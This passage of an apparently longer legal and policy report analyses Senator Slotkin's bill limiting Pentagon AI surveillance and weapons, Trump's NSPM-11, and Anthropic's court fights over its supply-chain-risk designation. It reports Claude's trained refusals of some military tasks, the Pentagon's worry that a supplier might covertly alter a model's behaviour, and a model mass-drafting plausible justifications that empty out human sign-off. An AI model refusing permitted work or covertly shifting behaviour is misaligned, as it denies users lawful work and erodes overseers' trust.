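The clause applies regardless of how many people are monitored, although Senator Slotkin's office summarized it as a ban on "domestic mass surveillance". An analyst who asked a model to reconstruct one woman's week from purchased phone records would need a legal reason specific to her. Anthropic's limit might not have applied to a search about one person.

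The clause also covers profiling, which OpenAI's amended contract does not mention. That contract prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, and Slotkin's clause omits the word "deliberate". The government might argue that analyzing data it already holds isn't surveillance, but it would struggle to deny that using a model to infer people's politics is profiling.

Slotkin probably had purchased data in mind when she wrote "regardless of the origin". Her wording would also apply to messages that the National Security Agency collects abroad, a point on which the bill is stricter than Anthropic was. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The Spokesman-Review reported that Anthropic agreed to let the agency use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused to allow analysis of commercial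 bulk data on Americans.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in court. But in the brief filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they say this reported concession raises questions about where the company drew its line. The material may include Americans' messages that the government gathered without a warrant. Under the bill, the agency would need an individualized basis before using a model to profile someone in Ohio, even if it had lawfully intercepted that person's messages while monitoring a foreigner.

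Current rules on this material depend heavily on the search terms an analyst enters. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that searching for an American's name or email address triggers restrictions and leaves a record. But if the analyst asks a model who is organizing a protest, the model may find the same American without anyone entering an identifier. Slotkin's clause would still apply because it restricts the profiling, regardless of the search term.

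The clause restricts only the use of AI, so the Pentagon could still buy and store the data, and search it without AI. For example, US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. The bill defines AI broadly, but a tool that only displays phones would probably not count as AI, because it makes no prediction or recommendation.

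### Whom it protects, and from which agencies

The clause's first sentence would protect people in the United States, regardless of their nationality. It would cover a French student in Detroit but not an American working in Paris. Some descriptions of the bill get this wrong. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* describes a ban on mass surveillance of "American individuals or groups", and Senator Slotkin's office promised in its press release to stop the Pentagon from using AI "to spy on Americans".

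It is unclear whether Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers foreigners in the United States. Amodei wrote of "mass domestic surveillance", which suggests that location matters, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limit as one on "mass surveillance of Americans". A mass search of foreign students' phone records in Michigan might violate the limit as Amodei worded it but not as the court described it.

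The Pentagon's 2016 intelligence manual sets rules for information about "U.S. persons", who are mostly citizens and permanent residents. A rule based on location is probably easier to apply to data, because an analyst looking at an unnamed phone in Chicago can see where it is but not its owner's citizenship.

The clause's second sentence is not limited to people in the United States, so it might protect an American at a demonstration in Paris, but only if the Pentagon had no other purpose in watching.

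Neither Slotkin's clause nor Anthropic's limit gives foreigners abroad much protection. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, criticized Anthropic for objecting only to domestic surveillance, since American constitutional law already leaves most people outside the country unprotected. Irion wants binding international rules on privacy, which a bill about the Pentagon could not create. The bill could have protected foreigners abroad from the Pentagon's own AI, but that would have restricted much of the Pentagon's ordinary intelligence work.

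The clause binds only the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It does not cover the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which also buy Americans' data. In a March letter on domestic surveillance, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) described a no-bid contract for two AI-powered tracking systems. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, had issued it the year before. One system follows devices within an area on a map, and the other builds a kind of daily profile of the people it watches. The bill would not affect either system.

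Just Security argues that Homeland Security and the Justice Department have so far been the main agencies the Trump administration has used against Americans who oppose its policies. If so, Slotkin's clause guards against a threat that has mostly come from outside the Pentagon. The clause could also be easy to avoid. It would apply if ICE asked the National Security Agency to run a model on location records, but probably not if the NSA gave ICE the records and ICE used its own model.

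### An example: phones at a protest

Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency buys a month of location records, without names, for 500,000 phones in an American city. An analyst has a model pick out every phone that was at any of three protests, work out where each one is at night, and match those places to address records and social media accounts. The model returns a list of 6,000 people.

The numbers are invented, but the agency does keep the American location records it buys in a separate database. According to the ACLU and CDT, analysts need only internal approval to search it.

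**Existing law.** If the government had forced a company to hand over the records, that would have been a search under the Fourth Amendment, as the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States*. That case concerned a "geofence" warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones that were in a given area. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

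Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the 6–3 majority that people who use their phones in ordinary ways are not sharing private information "which then can be freely passed on to the government", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This would help someone challenging a government purchase of such information, because selling it is one way of passing it on. But intelligence officials have distinguished purchases from compelled disclosure. They have also suggested that gathering intelligence may be a "special need" that the location cases do not cover, and that a seller can consent to the sale.

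The statutes leave much the same gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications companies, but not what it buys from brokers. The agency could therefore claim that its purchase and search were lawful, provided it had some purpose other than punishing dissent. It might say it was protecting troops, such as the more than 8,000 National Guard members and Marines President Trump sent to six American cities in 2025 to police protests.

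Anthropic's limit would almost certainly have prohibited the search, which closely resembles the example Amodei gave in his February statement. But the limit covered only Anthropic's models, and the company could not have seen the analyst's request.

The bill's clause would prohibit the search too, whichever company supplied the model, because the analyst is profiling people in the United States. It would apply even though the agency bought the data. The agency may have had a lawful reason to buy the dataset, but that reason could not be specific to any of the 6,000 people, because the agency did not know who they were until the model found them.

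A lawyer for the agency might reply that, because the clause refers to "individuals or groups", a reason for watching a group covers everyone in it. Just Security notes that the administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe as terrorists, which creates an opening to investigate Americans with even weak connections to them. The agency might then define its group as everyone who marched with a supposedly connected organization. That reading would make "individualized" nearly meaningless. A court would probably reject it for a crowd of 6,000 but might accept it for a small, organized cell.

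The lawyer's other reply is that the agency supplied a reason for each person after the model found them. The natural reading of a ban on monitoring "without" a basis is that the basis must come first, although Slotkin did not write that into the bill. If the basis could come later, the agency could search everyone and then look for justifications in the results.

### What counts as an "articulable legal basis"

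The bill does not define the phrase, so a court might read it strictly or loosely. "Articulable" is a familiar word in American law. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who stops and frisks someone must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify it. The officer needs more than a hunch but does not need a warrant. If Slotkin meant something similar, an analyst would need facts that gave reason to suspect the particular person.

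But Slotkin wrote "legal basis" rather than "facts", so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the agency only has to name a legal authority for watching the person, such as the executive order on foreign intelligence. Because that order is broad, this reading would reduce the clause to something like a requirement to obey existing law.

The one-page summary from Slotkin's office slightly supports this reading, because it says the clause "reinforces these existing protections". The best argument against this reading is the phrase "regardless of the origin of the data used". The existing rules differ greatly depending on whether the government bought data, intercepted it or demanded it from a company, so the origin would still matter if the clause merely repeated those rules.

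The ACLU and CDT describe how the government secretly interpreted a law that let it obtain records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. It took "relevant" to include records of nearly every domestic phone call, on the theory that a few might prove useful later. "Individualized" is less vague and should be harder to interpret this broadly, since a program that covers everybody is almost the opposite of an individualized one.

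AI could also weaken the requirement by making justifications quick to write. Human analysts would need a long time to write a separate one for each of 6,000 people, so they would have to decide who was worth the effort. A language model could draft all 6,000 in an afternoon, and Slotkin's clause does not require a person to write or even read the legal basis. Just Security raises a similar concern about the rules for deleting intercepted messages, which let agencies keep material longer if an official signs off on its intelligence value. A model could produce so many plausible reasons to keep messages that the official's signature would mean little.

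### Who would check

The bill does not say who decides whether a legal basis is good enough. It does not require a judge's approval, a report to Congress or a written record, and a basis can be "articulable" even if nobody has written it down. Slotkin did require detailed notices to Congress when the secretary waives the limits on autonomous weapons, so she might also have asked for at least a yearly count of the people the Pentagon had used AI to monitor.

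The lack of outside checks matters because agencies often interpret surveillance law in secret. The ACLU and CDT cite the warrantless wiretapping program that the National Security Agency began after the September 11 attacks. Government lawyers secretly approved it, and the public did not see their reasoning for years. People also rarely learn that an agency has watched them, which makes a breach hard to challenge in court.

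Other proposals are more specific. A surveillance reform bill summarized by the Office of Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, would require an electronic record of each search of certain foreign intelligence data. The record would include the search term, the date, the officer responsible and the facts that justified the search. For an automated search, the record would name the officer who caused it to run. If Slotkin's bill had a similar rule, an inspector general could compare the stated reasons with the people the Pentagon had profiled.

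Friedman and Citron (2024) would go further for indiscriminate bulk collection, requiring the government to be open about it, prove that it works, limit the harm and submit to judicial review. Slotkin instead chose to prohibit indiscriminate uses of AI and allow those with an individual justification. Her approach needs fewer procedures if the agencies obey the rule, but without records it would be difficult to find out whether they did.

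### What "solely" does

An agency can avoid the clause's second sentence, which sounds absolute, by having a second purpose. The Pentagon could not use AI only to monitor a protest, but it could more plausibly monitor one with AI to protect soldiers nearby or find a foreign agent in the crowd.

Agencies can usually find such a purpose. During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate antiwar, civil rights and women's groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. If this sentence had been law, the Army could have said it was preparing for riots.

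The summary from Slotkin's office describes a somewhat stricter rule, under which people should be free from monitoring "based solely on" their speech, association or assembly. That rule concerns why the Pentagon picked someone, whereas the bill concerns what the Pentagon hopes to achieve by monitoring them. If analysts selected people only because they had marched, but did so to predict who might attack a base, they would break the rule in the summary but not the second sentence of the bill.

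The first sentence makes this less serious, because the Pentagon would still need an individualized legal basis whatever its purpose. The word "solely" matters most if a lawyer has produced a weak legal basis, because the second sentence would then be the only protection.

Slotkin also had a reason to include the word, because without it a suspected spy might gain some protection from monitoring by going to rallies. She could have avoided this by saying instead that protected activity can never form part of the legal basis for monitoring. The Pentagon could then follow the suspect into a rally, but could not cite the rally as a reason for suspicion.

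### Could the clause block legitimate intelligence work?

Intelligence officials could object that the clause is too strict. The Spokesman-Review notes that government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it did not use "open-source" data about adversaries. Most of those adversaries are abroad, where the clause's first sentence does not apply. A worldwide dataset will include data from phones in the United States, but the Defense Intelligence Agency already separates that data from the rest, so it could run its models on the foreign data alone.

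The clause would stop the Pentagon from using AI to search a large population for suspects it had not yet identified, though the Pentagon could still use AI to monitor a known suspect in the United States. A court order to wiretap a suspected foreign agent would provide a very clear individualized legal basis for such monitoring, and a foreigner's suspicious contacts with a military engineer might also be enough.

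The clause could prevent valuable searches. Suppose counterintelligence officers learn that two of the 20,000 workers at a naval shipyard are passing secrets abroad, but do not know which two. They want a model to compare everyone's travel, spending and phone records. Since they have no reason to suspect any one worker over another, the clause would seem to forbid the search.

If the model found both spies and wrongly flagged 1% of the other workers, it would return about 202 names, and 200 of them would be innocent. Narrowing 20,000 suspects to 202 might help an investigator, but an innocent worker on the list might lose a security clearance because of a coincidence in their travel records. The model's real error rate may also be hard to measure. Just Security points out that if a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something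 else prevented the attack.

The Pentagon could instead ask the FBI, which the bill does not bind, to run the search, or it could compare the records without AI. Either option would do more to address the security concern than to protect the workers, who would face much the same scrutiny.

Base protection is harder to reconcile with the clause. Software that watches a fence and alerts guards when someone approaches is probably AI under the bill's definition, and it monitors people in the United States. Guards have an individual reason to watch someone who climbs the fence, but not everyone who walks past it. Software that looks for unusual behavior on the Pentagon's own computer networks raises a similar problem, because it monitors every employee to find the few who are stealing secrets.

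A court would probably try to avoid such results. It might hold that employees consent to monitoring when they log in, or that the power to defend a base is enough legal basis to watch anyone near its fence. But accepting such a general power would weaken the clause where it matters most, because the agency in the protest example could then claim that its general power to protect troops is also enough. The secretary could not solve the problem with a waiver. Slotkin could have avoided most of it by adding narrow exceptions for people who consent and for the immediate surroundings of a base.

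## What the White House and the courts did about limits set by contract

On 5 June 2026, less than three months after Slotkin introduced her bill, President Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure that no AI supplier could block or switch off a system the military depends on. The order is part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, and it replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. By then Anthropic was fighting its designation in two courts, which later reached opposite conclusions.

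### Suppliers that can block or disable a model

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops need for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Trump did not mention usage restrictions, so it is unclear whether a contract term like Anthropic's would violate this policy. "Capability" most naturally refers to technical control, such as a remote off switch, and Anthropic had none over models the Pentagon was already running. Even Claude Gov's monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A government lawyer could still argue that a supplier can "prevent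 use" by threatening to sue or end the contract. Trump's stated aim of having AI tools that "will be available when they matter most" gives this broader reading some support.

The technical reading would cause more trouble for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's control over its safety software and its cloud-only delivery sound very much like a capability to prevent use. An agency that took NSPM-11 literally would have to ask OpenAI to give up some of this control.

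Refusals trained into a model are a harder case. If Claude declines a request because of its training, nobody at Anthropic is intervening, but the user still cannot complete the task. NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives. The Pentagon could cite this requirement when asking suppliers for models that rarely refuse.

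### When agencies must end a contract

NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The rule covers subcontractors, so it could affect a company that supplies its models through Palantir, as Anthropic did. Agencies can terminate a contract "for default", when the contractor has failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. A single refusal to accept new terms would probably not be a repeated pattern, though officials might cite months of failed negotiations as evidence of one.

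An agency can make exceptions for up to a year when it needs the company for national security, such as for urgent operations or testing. The agency's head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The waiver in Slotkin's bill also lasts up to a year, but the secretary would have to notify Congress, which NSPM-11 does not require.

These exceptions could matter for Anthropic, because parts of the government wanted its newest model even while the Pentagon was calling the company a risk. In April, Anthropic announced it would deploy the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that the district court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it around that time. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos.

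Ending a contract is much milder than designating a company a supply chain risk. The government stops buying but does not have to find that the company might sabotage its systems. Anthropic had offered in February to help the Pentagon leave on roughly these terms. Still, a supplier that depends on government work would have a strong reason to drop its restrictions before an agency decided it had shown a "pattern".

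### Surveillance and the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Like an "any lawful use" clause, this adds no limit beyond existing law, so it does not close the legal gap for purchased data. Trump also ruled out using AI to "censor free speech", but an agency can monitor a protest without censoring anyone.

The memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", while Slotkin's clause would protect everyone in the United States. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying privacy law as AI develops, but states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

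Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the weapons directive, 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. He did not say whether the new version should be stricter or looser. He wanted the military to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase might mean that people must stay in charge of weapons, that suppliers must stay out of military decisions, or both.

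Parts of the memorandum point toward keeping human oversight. Trump criticized America's competitors for using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and he required AI systems to be "controllable". NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". "As needed" is about as flexible as "appropriate", but if the Pentagon applied the definition strictly to weapons, it could not release a drone that nobody could watch or recall, which the 2023 directive may allow.

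Senator Gallego sent Hegseth his questions about the rewrite on 12 June, a week after the memorandum. Tan argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version without releasing it. The 2023 text, which Slotkin's bill cites by date, presumably remains the Pentagon's policy until a replacement takes effect.

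### Why there were two cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Congress had assigned disputes under each law to a different court. Anthropic could challenge the designation under the older law in a federal district court. To challenge the one under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, it had to petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Parloff, who covered a hearing in San Francisco for the legal publication Lawfare, describes them as similar suits over designations made at about the same time.

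| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Company's chance to respond | The law sets no hearing beforehand | Before the exclusion, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
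| Where a company can sue | District court | D.C. Circuit only |

### The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California heard the first case. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* of 26 March temporarily stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left the department free to switch to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

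In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. It argued that Anthropic had not engaged in protected speech because this was a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed because contract talks can raise matters of great public concern and Amodei had argued about these talks in public.

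She drew the government's reasons from its own statements, including Hegseth's complaints of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" and the remarks about the press in Emil Michael's memorandum. She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before the formal risk assessment made little sense unless Hegseth wanted to make a public example of the company.

The government could still have won by showing that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin rejected this defense for several reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years and had praised Claude throughout. Nobody at the department had recorded concern about a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government also told the court that it feared Anthropic might secretly change its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took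 this as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have protected the company.

This last inference is clever but not conclusive. The government could answer that the refusal itself was informative, because a company willing to lose a large contract over a principle might also train that principle into its models. But it had little evidence that Anthropic would do so in secret. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to Lin, that left only "trust" at issue.

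Courts usually give the government more freedom to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to the public's. Lin held that this leniency did not apply because the government had done much more than stop buying from Anthropic, as a customer might. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test.

Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it, and that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon itself had described that risk in 2012 as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government admitted procedural errors, which Lin found were not harmless. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president, along with claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order.

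Joel Thayer of AFPI disagreed with the ruling but accepted Lin's point that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". He thought she underestimated how much uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had signaled some sympathy for the government in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. They also acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They left "novel and difficult questions" for later, including what counts as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate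 Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 25 September the same three judges upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. They relied on Claude's trained refusals and on the dispute over its use in an overseas operation, which they said had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

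Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile governments and other bad actors, but the majority found no such requirement. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) recounts that the majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

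On this reading, a company that designs Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model's design to deny some of its functions, even though the company announces the restriction and believes it will prevent harm.

The majority's concern had some basis, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that these principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Even if the Pentagon had won the argument over the contract, it could still have found that Claude did not readily profile a group of protesters. Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon runs its own tests and can reject a model that refuses too much.

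Katsas and Rao also rejected the constitutional claims. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more AI regulation. They found no unfairness in the process, because the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then let it contest the decision.

#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She used the majority's methods of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses a "certainty" of manipulation, not just a risk.

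The disagreement is largely about the words "or otherwise manipulate". These words come after sabotage, the malicious insertion of unwanted functions and the extraction of data. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, which favors Henderson. In the majority's favor, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, so it evidently knew how to require bad intent and may have chosen not to for the rest.

 

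Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson and criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's definition is so broad that, taken literally, it would cover ordinary software that locks when a license expires, since the seller designed it to deny the customer its use. The Pentagon could not exclude such a seller on that basis alone, because the secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But courts tend to defer to the military on such findings, and according to CCIA the majority called for "more deference" here.

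### How far the two rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the statutes. A company that openly restricts its product might not be an "adversary" trying to "subvert" a system under the older law, but might still be a "person" who may "manipulate" a product under the newer one.

The First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term. Part of the difference is that Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's attempt to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, which look much more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own systems does. But she found retaliation in the formal designation too, and Hegseth made both designations at the same time. Henderson's dissent did not address this issue,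 so no judge on the appeals court adopted Lin's view of the First Amendment.

Neither court held that a supplier is forbidden to restrict how the military uses its model, or that the Pentagon must accept such restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so Anthropic could win every remaining appeal and still not get its two limits back into a contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on limits, because the Pentagon can respond by excluding the company from its contractors' work as well as its own, without showing that the company means any harm.

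The rulings leave several points open, including whether a contractual restriction alone is enough to make a supplier a risk. The D.C. Circuit relied on both Claude's trained refusals and the contract dispute, so a supplier whose model never refuses might argue that it is not. Henderson's description of the majority's rule suggests that this argument could fail if the supplier can enforce the restriction.

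It is also unclear how much protection suppliers such as OpenAI and Google get from the Pentagon's agreement to their terms. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions too, before deciding it no longer wanted them.

Anthropic did not ask either court to decide whether the two disputed uses are legal, so the rulings did not change the Pentagon's power to analyze purchased data about Americans or to use weapons that choose their own targets.

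### The contractors' objection and the government's answer

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Its litigation deputy, Burke Kappler, wrote on 2 October that the D.C. Circuit had turned a safeguard against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". He argued that the ruling treats open, legitimate license terms as hostile acts and leaves companies unsure which terms they can safely ask for.

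This uncertainty may lead contractors to limit their use of Claude more than the law requires. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists uses of Claude that the designation under the older law would not prohibit, including writing software for a national security system under a general license. But after the September ruling on the newer law, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a company with few other uses for Claude, dropping it may be cheaper than working out exactly where it is allowed.

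The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation, so its reply to such criticism has to come from its argument in court that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. Good evidence of this would be a serious reason to exclude a supplier. But a secret change would probably count as a supply chain risk under Henderson's narrower definition too. The Pentagon needs the majority's broader definition mainly for restrictions that a company discloses, which are the ones that worry CCIA.

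### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or before the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's decision. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

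Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought this one likely. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and he may have chosen them because they fit his prediction. The request for rehearing was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and the two sides had announced no settlement.

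Lin's final ruling in the San Francisco case, issued in August, probably made the paused appeal of the preliminary injunction moot, because a preliminary injunction lasts only until the final decision. To reverse the final ruling, the government would have to appeal it separately.

Even if Anthropic wins its rehearing, the Pentagon could still decline to buy Claude, and NSPM-11 lets it end contracts without calling a company a security risk. A company that lost its contract this way could sue for retaliation if it had criticized the government. Its case would be harder to win than Anthropic's was before Judge Lin, because the Pentagon would be acting as an ordinary customer.

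## What the defense authorization bill took from it

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft includes versions of all three of Slotkin's prohibitions, most of them weakened, within a much longer set of rules on reviewing and testing military AI. As of 7 December, Congress had not passed a final act, and negotiators had not published a compromise text.

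### Whose text the committee used

A week before the committee finished, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to be in the "base text", the draft to which members offer amendments. Arms Control Today reports that the text largely follows a different bill, introduced on 8 June by Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

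Both accounts are partly right. The main provisions are in section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). One short subsection lists forbidden uses of AI, covering the same three subjects as Slotkin's bill. It repeats her phrases "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" and "regardless of the origin of the data used" word for word. Almost nothing else in the section resembles her bill. The phrases may have reached the committee through the Coons–Reed bill, but Slotkin introduced hers almost three months earlier, so they probably started with her.

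The Republican majority accepted the text, which begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. Some Republicans had also become more openly wary of letting machines make decisions. Vice President JD Vance had just told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". Slotkin voted against the committee's draft as a whole, though her statement on the vote cited her limits on AI.

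### The three prohibitions side by side

| | AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | Committee draft, section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in "the execution of launching or detonating" | No AI for "the decision to initiate" a launch or detonation |
| Monitoring people in the United States | Needs "an individualized, articulable legal basis" | Allowed if it follows "applicable provisions of law" |
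| Monitoring protected activity, such as protest | Banned if that is the sole purpose | No separate rule |
| Lethal force by autonomous weapons | Appropriate human judgment and supervision | Appropriate human judgment |
| Directive 3000.09 | Cites the version of 25 January 2023 | Writes its own, similar rules into law |
| Waiver | Secretary only, for a year, with an error-rate test | None, but a broad reservation for crises and war |

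Slotkin's wording on nuclear weapons arguably let a future president hand the decision to retaliate to an AI system, as long as human crews carried out the launch. The committee closed that gap by forbidding it, but created another. Its wording would allow an AI system to run the launch sequence after the president had decided, which Slotkin's would not.

"For the decision" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that AI may not make the decision, but a strict reader could take it to bar software that advises the president or warns of an incoming attack. The Pentagon would surely resist that reading, since it would rule out tools that might help officers recognize a false alarm.

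The surveillance clause changed the most. Slotkin's version would have required a legal reason specific to the person or group. The committee instead made an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Intelligence agencies already believe they can lawfully buy location records and search them without a warrant, so they could argue that running an AI model over those records fits the exception. Suppose again that an agency buys the records of 500,000 phones and has a model pick out 6,000 protesters. Slotkin's clause would prohibit this, but the committee's would probably allow it unless a court or Congress changed the law on purchased data.

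The committee did add the "collection, querying, or analysis" of information to the list of restricted activities. This would answer the government's argument that searching data it already holds is not surveillance, but it achieves little because the exception covers anything lawful. That exception comes close to writing Hegseth's "any lawful use" standard into statute. Arms Control Today calls the draft "less specific" about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

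Even this clause may not apply to surveillance. A later subsection limits "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, which would exclude a model that profiles protesters. But a prohibition is arguably not a "requirement", and courts try not to read a law in a way that makes part of it pointless. The section also orders privacy assessments for AI that uses records protected by the Privacy Act of 1974, which would be odd if it concerned only weapons. Perhaps someone narrowed the section late in the drafting without adjusting the rest.

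### How much human control over weapons

The committee dropped "supervision" from the ban on autonomous weapons but required some supervision elsewhere. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons that use AI, and operators would have to keep a way to switch off a weapon that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. Taken alone, these rules would set a minimum requirement that Slotkin's bill lacks, which is that a person can always stop the weapon.

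However, a more detailed part of the section requires that weapons let people supervise and stop an attack only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that a stop command is not appropriate for a drone designed to find targets where the enemy jams radio links. Courts usually apply a specific rule over a general one that conflicts with it, so they might well apply the weaker requirement.

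The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which critics of Slotkin's bill had called a loophole. It set out two levels for weapons:

- Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they malfunction.
- Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high risk.

These risk levels determine how much testing a weapon needs, but not how closely a commander should watch it or when to approve an attack. The Pentagon would still decide how much human judgment is enough. Nearly all the weapons covered would presumably fall into Level 2 anyway, since the section applies only to lethal autonomous weapons.

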